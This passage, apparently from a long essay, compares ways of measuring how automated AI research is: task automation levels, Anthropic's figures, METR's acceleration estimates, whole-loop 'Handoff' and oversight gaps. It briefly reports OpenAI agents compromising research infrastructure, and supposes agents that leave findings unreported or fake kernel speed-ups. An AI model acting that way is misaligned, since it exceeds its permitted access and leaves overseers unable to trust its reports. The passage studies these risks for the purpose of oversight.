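- Claude "led" 26% of the work, meaning that it was at AL4. In February the figure had been under 1%.
- Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured, so nothing was at AL5.

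If more than 90% of Anthropic's research in August was at AL3 or above and 26% was at AL4, then at least 64% was at AL3, where a person directs the AI closely and makes the decisions. AL3 was therefore the normal way of working there. A journalist could accurately have written that AI was collaborating in over 90% of the company's research, leading 26% of it, or running none of it alone, and each description would have given readers a very different idea of how automated the research was.

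To get these figures, according to IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It organised them into a tree of 542 nodes, of which 378 are the most detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic therefore used Epoch AI's ratings with its own task list, which is several times as long as the original.

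This is a better basis than three researchers' impressions from outside, but a Claude model is still judging how independently Claude works. It might credit Claude with work that a person steered subtly or in an unrecorded conversation. Rating a sample by hand and comparing those ratings with the model's would show how reliable the model's ratings are.

### How much each task counts

A percentage of work also depends on how much weight each task category gets. The share of work at or above level *k* is the total weight of the categories automated to at least that level, divided by the total weight of all categories.

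Suppose that in a month a small laboratory writes 1,000 pieces of experiment code at AL4, handles 200 alerts from training runs at AL3, chooses 50 experiments at AL2, and makes two decisions about large training runs at AL1. If every piece of work counts equally, AI leads 80% of the total. If each of the four categories counts equally, AI leads 25%. If work is weighted by the hours people spend on it, the share could be 10% or less, because people have little left to do on the experiment code.

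None of these weightings is wrong, but they measure different things. Counting pieces of work gives too much weight to whatever AI does in bulk. Counting human hours understates AI's share, because a task that AI took over completely would drop out of the total. Neither gives much weight to the two decisions about large training runs, which may matter more than everything else the laboratory did that month. Companies that want others to compare their percentages need to publish the weights along with the levels.

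The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may have been so fast partly because of where the cut-off between levels falls. If many tasks were near the top of AL3 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all into AL4 together. The absence of AL5 work could mean that Claude was unable to do any of the tasks alone, or that Anthropic wanted people to keep approving work that Claude could have finished without them. The levels describe how people and AI divide the work, which depends as much on a company's caution as on a model's ability.

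The figure for AL3 and above can hardly rise any further, so the shares at AL4 and AL5 will be more informative for the next year or so. Pistillo and colleagues similarly say that simpler measures, such as the share of code that AI writes, have reached their ceiling or soon will. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of November, and that share would be much the same whether people or Claude decided what the code was for.

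### Who checks the numbers

Anthropic graded itself, just as a carmaker does under J3016. It has said it will give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor measurements like these. An early example of such access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined the related question of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but that check was dropped partway through the assessment.

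The redactions may be justified, since a detailed account of which tasks AI does well would help competitors. But readers then have to trust the assessors' judgement. A level for each task category reveals less than the evidence behind it, so companies could publish the levels even where they had to withhold the evidence.

Anthropic published only overall shares. Pistillo and colleagues want automation levels for each category, partly because an average can hide a line of research that AI already runs from start to finish. OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed at each type of task on Epoch AI's list, but does not give automation levels.

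### Ratings from a much smaller project

Ratings of this kind also exist for a project with public code, data and training logs. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes how two Chinese institutes trained a language model with about 7.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers used AI agents throughout the project to process data, run experiments, and evaluate and deploy the model. The agents shared a library of tested scripts, workflows and notes from earlier debugging.

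Nine of the main contributors then assessed how autonomously the agents had worked. They rated experimentation, monitoring and deployment higher than the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms, which depended more on human judgement and direction.

One decision in the project shows how closely experimentation and architecture design are connected. The team wanted a form of "attention", the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others, that needed less computation. It trained six versions of the model on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each and compared their speed and prediction error. The fastest version had an error of 1.93, the same as the standard design, while a slightly slower one reached 1.92. The team chose the fastest. Launching the six runs and recording the results is experimentation, while deciding which designs to test and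 whether an improvement of 0.01 is worth a loss of speed is architecture design. An agent could do all of the experimentation and leave the direction of the project entirely to people.

Assigning a level to each task also helps clarify loose language in the paper itself. The ZGCM Team writes in its summary that swarms of agents "autonomously manage" the computing cluster, the data and the quick diagnostic tests, but in its introduction it calls the same agents "researcher-directed". The two descriptions could apply to different tasks, or both could apply to one task at AL4, where AI does most of the work and a person has set the goal.

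Nine people rating their own project is weak evidence, and they may have been proud of the workflow they had built. But unlike Anthropic's raters, they had done the work and knew where they had stepped in. The pattern in their ratings also makes sense, because a failed deployment is usually obvious within minutes, so an agent can try again, while a poor choice of architecture may not become obvious until the team has spent most of its budget.

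### Earlier scales for AI systems and agents

The idea of levels for AI is older than the effort to apply it to AI research. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, cited the driving levels as a model of how shared definitions can help people discuss policy and progress. Its main scale graded ability from "emerging", about the standard of an unskilled person, to "superhuman", better than everyone. It graded narrow and general systems separately, so a program that outperformed all people at one scientific problem could be superhuman without being close to general intelligence.

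Morris and colleagues added a separate scale for autonomy, on which AI progresses from a tool to a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an agent that acts by itself. They stressed that greater ability makes more autonomy possible but does not require it, so a company might reasonably use a very capable model as a consultant. Anthropic's zero at AL5 could therefore reflect either a limit on what its models can do or a choice to give them less autonomy.

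K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang took up autonomy alone in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They named each of their five levels after the user's role:

1. The *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. The *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with it.
3. The *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. The *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something risky.
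5. The *observer* can watch the agent and switch it off.

Like Mobileye's "eyes-on, hands-off" labels for cars, this scheme describes what is left for the person to do. It also separates roles that Epoch AI groups together. At AL4, a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves", which could describe either a consultant who talks to the agent every hour or an approver who hears from it once a week. That difference is large for a company deciding how many people it needs or a regulator asking whether anyone is paying attention.

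Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel borrowed more directly from the driving levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They treated autonomy as one of four properties of an agent, along with its ability to affect its surroundings, the complexity of its goals and the range of tasks it can handle. This gives each agent a profile rather than a single number. J3016 ranks an airport shuttle above a much more capable Level 3 car. A profile avoids this problem because a narrow agent that needs no supervision scores high on autonomy but low on range, although a profile is harder to summarize than a single level.

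Takahashi's scale for AI that does science also borrows from the SAE levels, but has seven levels. Because the proposed scales have five, six or seven levels, "Level 4 research" is ambiguous unless the speaker names the scale.

### What changes at the top

These schemes differ most in how they define their highest step. The table includes the end point that Pistillo and colleagues call "Handoff", although it is a state of a whole company rather than a level on a scale.

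| Scheme | What happens at the top | How it treats the domain |
|---|---|---|
| J3016 | The limit on the domain disappears, and people still choose the destination | Each feature below Level 5 must have a stated domain |
| Epoch AI | A person has little or no part in one task | The task is named, but not the conditions |
| Morris and colleagues (autonomy) | AI acts by itself as an agent | A separate scale distinguishes narrow from general systems |
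| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | The user can only watch or switch the agent off | A proposed certificate would cover the agent's environment |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The agent needs no human involvement | Range of tasks is a separate property |
| Pistillo and colleagues (Handoff) | No person directs, performs, reviews or authorises AI R&D | All AI R&D at one company |

The top step in J3016 changes only where the car can go, whereas the top step in the other schemes removes a person from the work. "Full automation" of research therefore usually means something closer to Level 4 than to Level 5, and readers can infer little about the range of research a company's AI can handle from a claim that the company has reached it.

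Epoch AI's scheme also differs from J3016 in grading part of the choice of goals. Its task list includes deciding what experiment to run next, which can in principle reach AL5 like any other task. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the list covers research decisions, such as whether to commit a large amount of computing power to a project, but not safety decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. Every task on the list could therefore reach AL5 whether or not humans still make those safety decisions.

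None of the schemes for AI research has a real equivalent of the operational design domain. "Monitoring runs at AL4" omits the cost of the runs, though the same agent might warrant AL4 for runs that cost a thousand dollars and AL2 for runs that cost a hundred million. The certificate that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose comes closest. It would be much like a usage specification, but a third party would issue it instead of the manufacturer, stating the highest level at which an agent may operate given its model, tools and environment.

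Pistillo and colleagues suggest a more practical substitute. They would plot the automation level of research tasks against the resources that agents can use without human approval, especially computing power for experiments and access to training runs and tests. They compare an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that designs new models. The first can affect only how efficiently a model runs, while the second could affect how its successor is trained and tested. A limit on resources is easier to write down than a list of all the conditions research might involve, and a company can enforce it through its own computer systems. However, such a limit describes what an agent is allowed to do rather than the conditions in which the agent works well.

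### California's recommendation

California may be the first place to require such measurements by law. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September 2026, and *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the results on 18 November. The recommendations include state safety standards for all AI developers, independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. They also call for "transparency into automated AI R&D" and the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor without human input.

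The announcement does not name a scale. Pistillo and colleagues say that the full report, by the state's Government Operations Agency, recommends requiring companies to report information similar to Anthropic's automation levels. The recommendations are not yet law. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on legislation then, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

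A cap on self-improvement needs a more precise definition than a reporting requirement does. A rough percentage is useful to a legislator who wants to know whether automation is rising, but a cap needs a threshold that a company can be shown to have crossed. "Without human input" is a poor threshold because a company could avoid crossing it by having someone click "approve" before each new training run. On Anthropic's August figures, a limit starting at AL4 would have affected about a quarter of its measured work, and one starting at AL5 would have affected none. A company near either threshold would have the same incentive to choose a lower level that Widen and Koopman saw in Tesla's case.

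California has a partial means of checking how companies rate themselves, which J3016 lacks. A law that Newsom signed in September creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and another sets up a state register of AI auditors. Research automation levels should also be easier for them to check than driving levels, because driving levels depend on design intent. An auditor with access to a laboratory's records could review a few hundred recent tasks, see who made the decisions, and compare the result with the company's own ratings.

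## The case for measuring the research process as a whole

The levels describe research tasks one at a time, but forecasters and lawmakers mostly want to know about the whole process, such as whether people are still part of it and how quickly it produces better models. A company could publish an accurate, audited level for every task and still leave outsiders unsure how automated its research is. Some researchers would therefore define automation by the whole research loop, or by its effect on progress.

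### What an average can hide

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, but that figure doesn't show how the AI-led work was spread across lines of research. If there were twenty equally sized lines, AI might lead about a quarter of the tasks in each, while people do or closely direct the rest. Or it might lead every task in five lines and none in the other fifteen. The company-wide share would be about the same, but in the second case AI would already lead five lines of research from start to finish.

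Pistillo and colleagues call such a line a "closed loop" and object to company-wide shares because they can hide one. This matters most if the line concerns training methods, since its results go into the next model, which may then be better at the same research. Some early examples come close to this. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was setting the direction.

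Pistillo and colleagues propose keeping the levels and adding a flag for any line of research in which AI leads every task, so the objection counts more against averaging the levels than against having them. Calling these loops "closed" can also overstate how automated they are, because a task counts as AI-led from AL4 upward, and at AL4 a person still supervises and approves.

### When the last person leaves

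Pistillo and colleagues set a much stricter test for full automation. Handoff, their name for the transfer of AI R&D to AI agents, is complete only when agents develop their own successors and no person directs, performs, reviews or authorises any of the work. The agents must have both the ability and the authority to do all of these things. If a company's models were able to do all the work, but its chief scientist still had to approve each large training run, Handoff would be incomplete.

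This end point differs from Level 5 in three ways. Completed Handoff includes choosing the research direction, whereas a person still chooses a Level 5 car's destination. A Level 5 car may get advice from a remote assistant, but Handoff is unfinished if humans direct or review any of the work. Level 5 depends on what the manufacturer designed the car to do, while Handoff depends on what happens inside the company, which could undo it by appointing a human reviewer.

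Handoff is less demanding than Level 5 in that it sets no minimum range of work. A small company that did only one narrow kind of AI research could complete handoff by automating that research, much as a driverless airport shuttle needs no driver on its one route.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses a looser whole-loop definition in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). His definition requires an AI system powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved, and he puts the chance of such a system existing by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Because this forecast is about ability, it could come true while Handoff remained incomplete, since a company could have such a system for years and keep people in charge of it. Pistillo and colleagues nevertheless cite Clark's essay when they write that AI companies expect to complete Handoff in 2027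 or 2028.

Whole-loop definitions make the meaning of "full" clear, but they give little warning. A company where people did nothing except approve one training run a year would not have completed Handoff, although almost everything that worries its critics would already have happened.

### The slowest step

Task levels also say little about speed, because a process with many steps can go only as fast as its slowest ones allow. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this argument in 1967 about programs that can run only partly in parallel. Applied to research, suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the work, measured by the time it used to take people, and does that share *s* times as fast. Then:

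speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The two terms in the denominator are the time people still need and the time AI needs, as fractions of the original total. If AI does 90% of a 100-day project 100 times as fast as people did, its share takes 0.9 days and the people's share still takes 10, so the project lasts 10.9 days and the speed-up is about 9. If AI does 99% of it at the same speed, the project lasts just under 2 days and the speed-up is about 50.

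| Share of the original work that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

On these assumptions, a company that reported 90% one year and 99% the next would have made its research more than five times as fast, even though the increase looks small. Once the 10% still done by people sets the pace, better AI makes little difference unless it takes over some of that 10%. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to keep automating because, by this argument, each further step gives a larger gain than the one before. They quote Anthropic as saying that Claude spends around 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input. If the waiting stopped and nothing else changed, a session would finish in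 a fifth of the time. The company would gain less if its staff already ran other sessions during the waits.

Anthropic's published shares can't go directly into the formula, because the formula uses the time that people no longer spend on the work, and a level doesn't measure that. Most of the work was at AL3, where people still spend time directing the AI.

The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the mix of work stays fixed, and the second assumption is doubtful. Suppose a researcher used to spend two days choosing an experiment and three days writing the code for it. If AI writes the code 100 times as fast, the formula gives a speed-up of about 2.5, since the two days of choosing remain. But if there were ten candidate experiments, the researcher could skip most of the choosing and have agents try them all, and the work could then go faster than the formula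 allows.

Running ten experiments in place of one takes more computing power, though. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading researchers that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than companies do today.

The mix of tasks can also change in ways that slow people down. They may have the new job of reading the agents' logs, or agents may produce a lot of code for ideas nobody would previously have thought worth trying. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday in November 2026, but its research was not necessarily going 5.7 times as fast. Amdahl's formula is therefore more useful as a warning against treating a share of tasks as a speed-up than as a way of forecasting speed-ups.

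### Measuring the rate at Anthropic

Someone who cares about speed could measure it directly. Unlike a carmaker's declared level, a rate of progress is a number that other people can calculate and dispute. METR tried to calculate one in its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

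The main public measurement uses an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that Anthropic's models improved on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

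The result depends on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and 1.4 when the index includes models from other companies. METR suggested that the lower figure may have arisen because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because the company tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do. The tests are also becoming too easy for the newest models, and they consist mainly of problems with clear answers, so progress on them may not carry over to messier work.

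Finding the cause is harder than measuring the rate. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The graphs alone can't show how much AI helped to develop those models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration it saw at Anthropic. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had probably helped start it in late 2025. On the simplest reading of that guess, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its former level.

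METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled even though AI was not fully autonomous in any of the work the company measured, so anyone waiting for AL5 would have missed the increase. This is perhaps the best evidence for measuring effects. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

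According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted evidence including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding. Readers would need that analysis most to judge whether Amdahl's argument applies.

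Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. The allocation of computing power is one of the three measurements Anthropic had proposed that AI companies report.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling overall progress may require a much larger change in researchers' work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates this change in three steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

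1. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If the two used to contribute equally, and the growth in computing power has not changed, better methods must now arrive three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to contribute twice as much as computing power, they must arrive 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and its cause, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
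2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights them equally, output rises with the square root of labour when computing power stays the same. Methods that arrive 2 to 3 times as fast therefore require 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Cotra's rough estimate for the current effect of AI is therefore a factor of 10.

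Cotra likens a tenfold increase to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from hiring ten times as many people, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The estimate is close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic's staff have given informally, but the match is weak support for it. METR's review in May found that a staff survey in Anthropic's earlier report provided little evidence, because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The calculation is also sensitive to the rate of progress it starts from. If progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, and AI caused all of the change, the first two steps require only about three times as much labour. People could therefore agree on a measured rate of progress and still disagree widely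 about how much work AI is doing.

### A threshold of two

Anthropic already uses a rate in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it will manage risks from more capable models. Cotra summarises the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

- The company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
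- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating AI R&D, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Unlike the Handoff criterion, a threshold like this can take effect while people still do much of the work. A company also could not evade it by keeping someone on to click "approve", since the click would not slow progress enough to hide the acceleration.

It is still hard to tell when a company has crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already met it. Both positions are compatible with METR's confidence interval, which runs from well below 2 to well above it. The baselines may also differ, because METR compared recent progress with the average since March 2024, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate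 before AI made much difference.

Anthropic had faced a similar question in August. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

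"Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly summarized a central estimate of just under 2, but it gave the public a different impression than "about 2" would have. A rate can be measured, but a company that holds the data also chooses how to announce the result. A carmaker similarly declares the automation level of its own cars, but in this case METR could recalculate the number and object to the wording once it had the figures.

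Outsiders without the figures can do much less. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models could also fit steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. The scores of unreleased models rule this out, and the most recent of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### Fourteen other measurements

A single rate leaves out a lot, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measurements. They cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving and how well people oversee the process. The table describes six of them and some weaknesses the paper acknowledges.

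| Measurement | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | Faster improvement in methods | The cause may be better data or larger training runs |
| Staff estimates of the time AI saves them | Which kinds of research AI speeds up | People get used to the tools, and stop counting tasks that AI has taken over |
| How researchers spend their hours | A shift from doing the work to directing and checking AI | It misses mental effort and thinking away from the screen |
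| Number of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people | Numbers may rise while the remaining human work holds everything else up |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences training runs and releases | Staff may understate it to protect their reputations |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by type of human review | Whether mistakes are getting past people | Checks designed for human errors may miss those that AI makes |

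Chan and colleagues don't think any one of these measurements is enough. For instance, if AI played a larger part in important decisions while its work contained more defects, the two trends together would be more worrying than either alone. Some of the measurements would reveal a company's strategy, so the paper suggests that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry.

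The entry on staff numbers follows from the bottleneck argument. Before full automation, AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, because the rest of the process can't proceed without it. A company could therefore hire more researchers as it automated, until it no longer needed them.

### Speed and responsibility

The main weakness of defining automation by its effect is that speed can change without automation, and automation without speed. A robotaxi crosses the city about as fast as an ordinary taxi, so measuring travel time would not reveal that the driver has gone. In research, a company could remove every person from the process and make slower progress than before because its AI had poor judgement, while another could double its progress with people still making every decision.

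CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, defines the automation of AI R&D as any use of AI that speeds up progress in it. That is reasonable for a workshop on the whole subject, but it doesn't establish when automation is full, because progress has no maximum speed. A threshold of twice the usual rate is a policy choice about when to take more care.

Defenders of levels can also reply that levels were designed to answer a different question, which is who is doing the work and who must step in. Suppose two laboratories both double their rate of progress. At one, a named engineer watches each large training run and can stop it. At the other, agents start and monitor the runs, and nobody would notice a fault until the following week. Both laboratories would be described by a rate of 2, but a regulator would want to treat them very differently.

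Chan and colleagues recognise this problem and distinguish the pace of progress from the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap, because agents produce more work to check and researchers lose their detailed knowledge of the code. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave fuller records than people do and can help to check one another's work. Knowing that progress has doubled isn't enough to determine whether the gap is widening or narrowing.

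Several of the measurements address oversight directly. One is a list of the actions that AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including actions that need no approval. For a training run, the list would show whether an agent may start, change or stop it without asking anyone. Such a list is much closer to a level of driving automation than to a rate of progress, because it records how the company has divided the work between people and machines.

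## Whether AI research can be given a bounded task and a stated domain

J3016 can define full automation because most people accept its boundary between operating a car in traffic and deciding where to go. AI R&D would need a similar boundary, but where to draw it is much less obvious.

### The layers of driving, applied to research

SAE International draws the three layers of driving as nested loops, and systems at Levels 3 to 5 take over the inner two. The table applies the same layers to research.

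| Layer | In driving | In AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Steering and braking | Writing code, starting runs and fixing bugs |
| Tactical | Choosing a speed or deciding to overtake | Choosing the next experiment on a given problem and interpreting the result |
| Strategic | Deciding whether and where to travel | Setting the research agenda and approving large training runs |

On this mapping, a fully automated research system would take a problem from a person and do everything needed to solve it, much as a Level 5 car takes an address and drives there. Companies have automated the operational layer most. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that agents excel at repairing research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and attendance has fallen. But people at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which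 results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a recent benchmark, separates the layers in nearly the same way. It defines "research taste" as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark fixes the problem in advance and tests the other two skills. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. Another model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports back. The Coder does the operational work and the Researcher does the tactical work, while Jaffe and Sherburn have already made the strategic choice of problem.

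Separating the two inner layers seems to do little harm, at least on small problems. The model Opus 4.8 scored 0.80 on the benchmark's main measure when it did both jobs as a single agent, and 0.84 when it designed experiments for a separate copy of itself to code, a difference well within the margin of error.

### A destination that changes on the way

In research, the strategic layer is harder to separate from the tactical one. A passenger going to the airport still wants to get there after a detour, but a research result often changes what the researcher wants. Suppose a team trying to keep a training run stable takes the tactical step of looking for the cause of the instability, and finds a few thousand corrupted documents. The best next project may then be to clean the whole dataset, which could be worth more than the original repair.

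Researchers also disagree about how to classify the choice of experiments. Pistillo and colleagues group it with the choice of research questions, under "direction-setting", and think handing either to AI agents greatly increases risk. Jaffe and Sherburn treat it as a separate skill from choosing the problem. Both divisions are reasonable because experiments vary so much. Repeating a test with one setting changed is like changing lanes, while spending a month of a company's computing power on one idea is closer to choosing the destination.

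Approving large runs also fits the driving model awkwardly. Pistillo and colleagues call this "authorization" and separate it from setting direction. J3016 has a rough equivalent, since whoever dispatches a driverless vehicle first checks that it is ready for service. But that check happens before the trip, whereas the people responsible for a long training run have to keep deciding whether to continue it.

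Even when a person formally chooses the research goal, as a passenger chooses a destination, the idea may have come from AI. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Scientists developing a particular question usually supplied it themselves, but those exploring new directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate.

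Something similar may be happening inside AI companies. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI staff attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. J3016 excludes software that picks destinations for a dispatcher, and applying the same rule to research would exclude some of the most important automation.

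A definition could still set the boundary by convention. It could say that a system does the whole task if it does everything between receiving a question and answering it, but must return to a person when a result gives reason to change the question. A change of goal would then count as leaving the domain. This is probably the best solution, but the system would call on its user far more often than a robotaxi calls on its passenger. It would also have to recognise that the question had changed. An agent that kept working on the instability problem and never mentioned the corrupted documents would have failed to return to a person when it should have, without making any visible mistake.

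### A draft domain for research

A Level 3 or 4 driving feature has limits that its manufacturer designed in and that the feature itself must monitor. For example, a motorway feature will not switch on in a village. A general-purpose research agent starts with no such limits and will attempt almost any job a researcher types in, even one it was not designed for. A company would therefore have to build the limits into the software around the agent, by controlling which jobs it may accept and which machines it can reach.

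The table uses invented numbers to illustrate what a domain statement might contain for two jobs. It is not an existing scheme. One job is to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out a single operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two large grids of numbers. The other is to choose a new architecture, the internal design of a model.

| Attribute | Speeding up chip code | Choosing an architecture |
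|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Rewrite listed kernels for one model of chip | Compare designs for one component of a language model with up to a billion parameters |
| How a result is checked | Same output as the old kernel, within a set tolerance, in less time | Prediction error on unseen text after training on 10 billion tokens |
| Cost and reversibility | Up to 100 chip-hours, and the old kernel stays available | Up to 10,000 chip-hours, and a full-size model built on the result would be very expensive to redo |
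| Length | Up to two days | Up to three weeks |
| Distance from earlier work | Known techniques, adapted to this chip | Known components in new combinations |
| Access to compute and data | One test machine, with no ability to edit the test | A small cluster and one dataset, with no access to the main training run |

Distance from earlier work is the hardest of these to specify, but TasteVal has a scale that might help. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort submissions into "tuned" (a known recipe with adjusted settings), "composed" (known parts in a new combination), "modified" (a known part with its structure changed) and "invented" (at least one part that does not exist in the literature). None of the 540 submissions they sampled from 18 models was "invented", and a search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found none either.

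The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the agents' lack of inventions does not show that AI cannot yet invent in this field. About 72% of the experts' submissions were composed, 20% tuned and 8% modified. Perhaps a problem that allows 40 hours on one chip gives nobody much reason to invent. Because no submissions contained inventions, TasteVal offers no evidence about how agents perform at that end of the scale, and a careful company would leave invention out of its stated domain.

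Access is the easiest limit to enforce, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down its service for running training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. In August it confined its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A domain limit on one system can hold while the research as a whole continues almost unchanged.

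### Speeding up chip code

With the domain in the table, the company would be promising that its agent will either return a faster kernel that passes the test or leave the old one in place. The old kernel works well as a minimal risk condition because, if the agent gets stuck, the company can keep using it and loses only some chip time.

Ordinary software can detect many exits from the domain without relying on the agent's judgement. It can refuse a job for a different chip, stop the agent after 100 chip-hours and reject a kernel whose output strays beyond the tolerance. It can also check whether a claimed speed is physically possible. If an operation has to read 6 gigabytes from memory and the chip can read 3,000 gigabytes a second, no kernel can finish in under 2 milliseconds. A reported time of half a millisecond would mean that the kernel skipped some of the work or that the timing was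 wrong.

The fixed test would miss a change in what people use the kernel for. Rounding errors that make no difference when a model answers a question might build up over weeks of training. If an engineer copied the new kernel into a training run, it would run in conditions the test never covered, and every automatic check would still pass. The domain statement would have to name the permitted use as well as the chip.

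OpenAI already runs a system of this general kind, the "Performance Factory" it described in November 2026, in which agents find and fix performance problems in ChatGPT. An alert starts the work, agents look for the cause, and an adversarial review tests their diagnosis before they attempt a repair. This is close to a domain with a clear starting condition, since the agents begin when a measured speed gets worse.

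### Choosing an architecture

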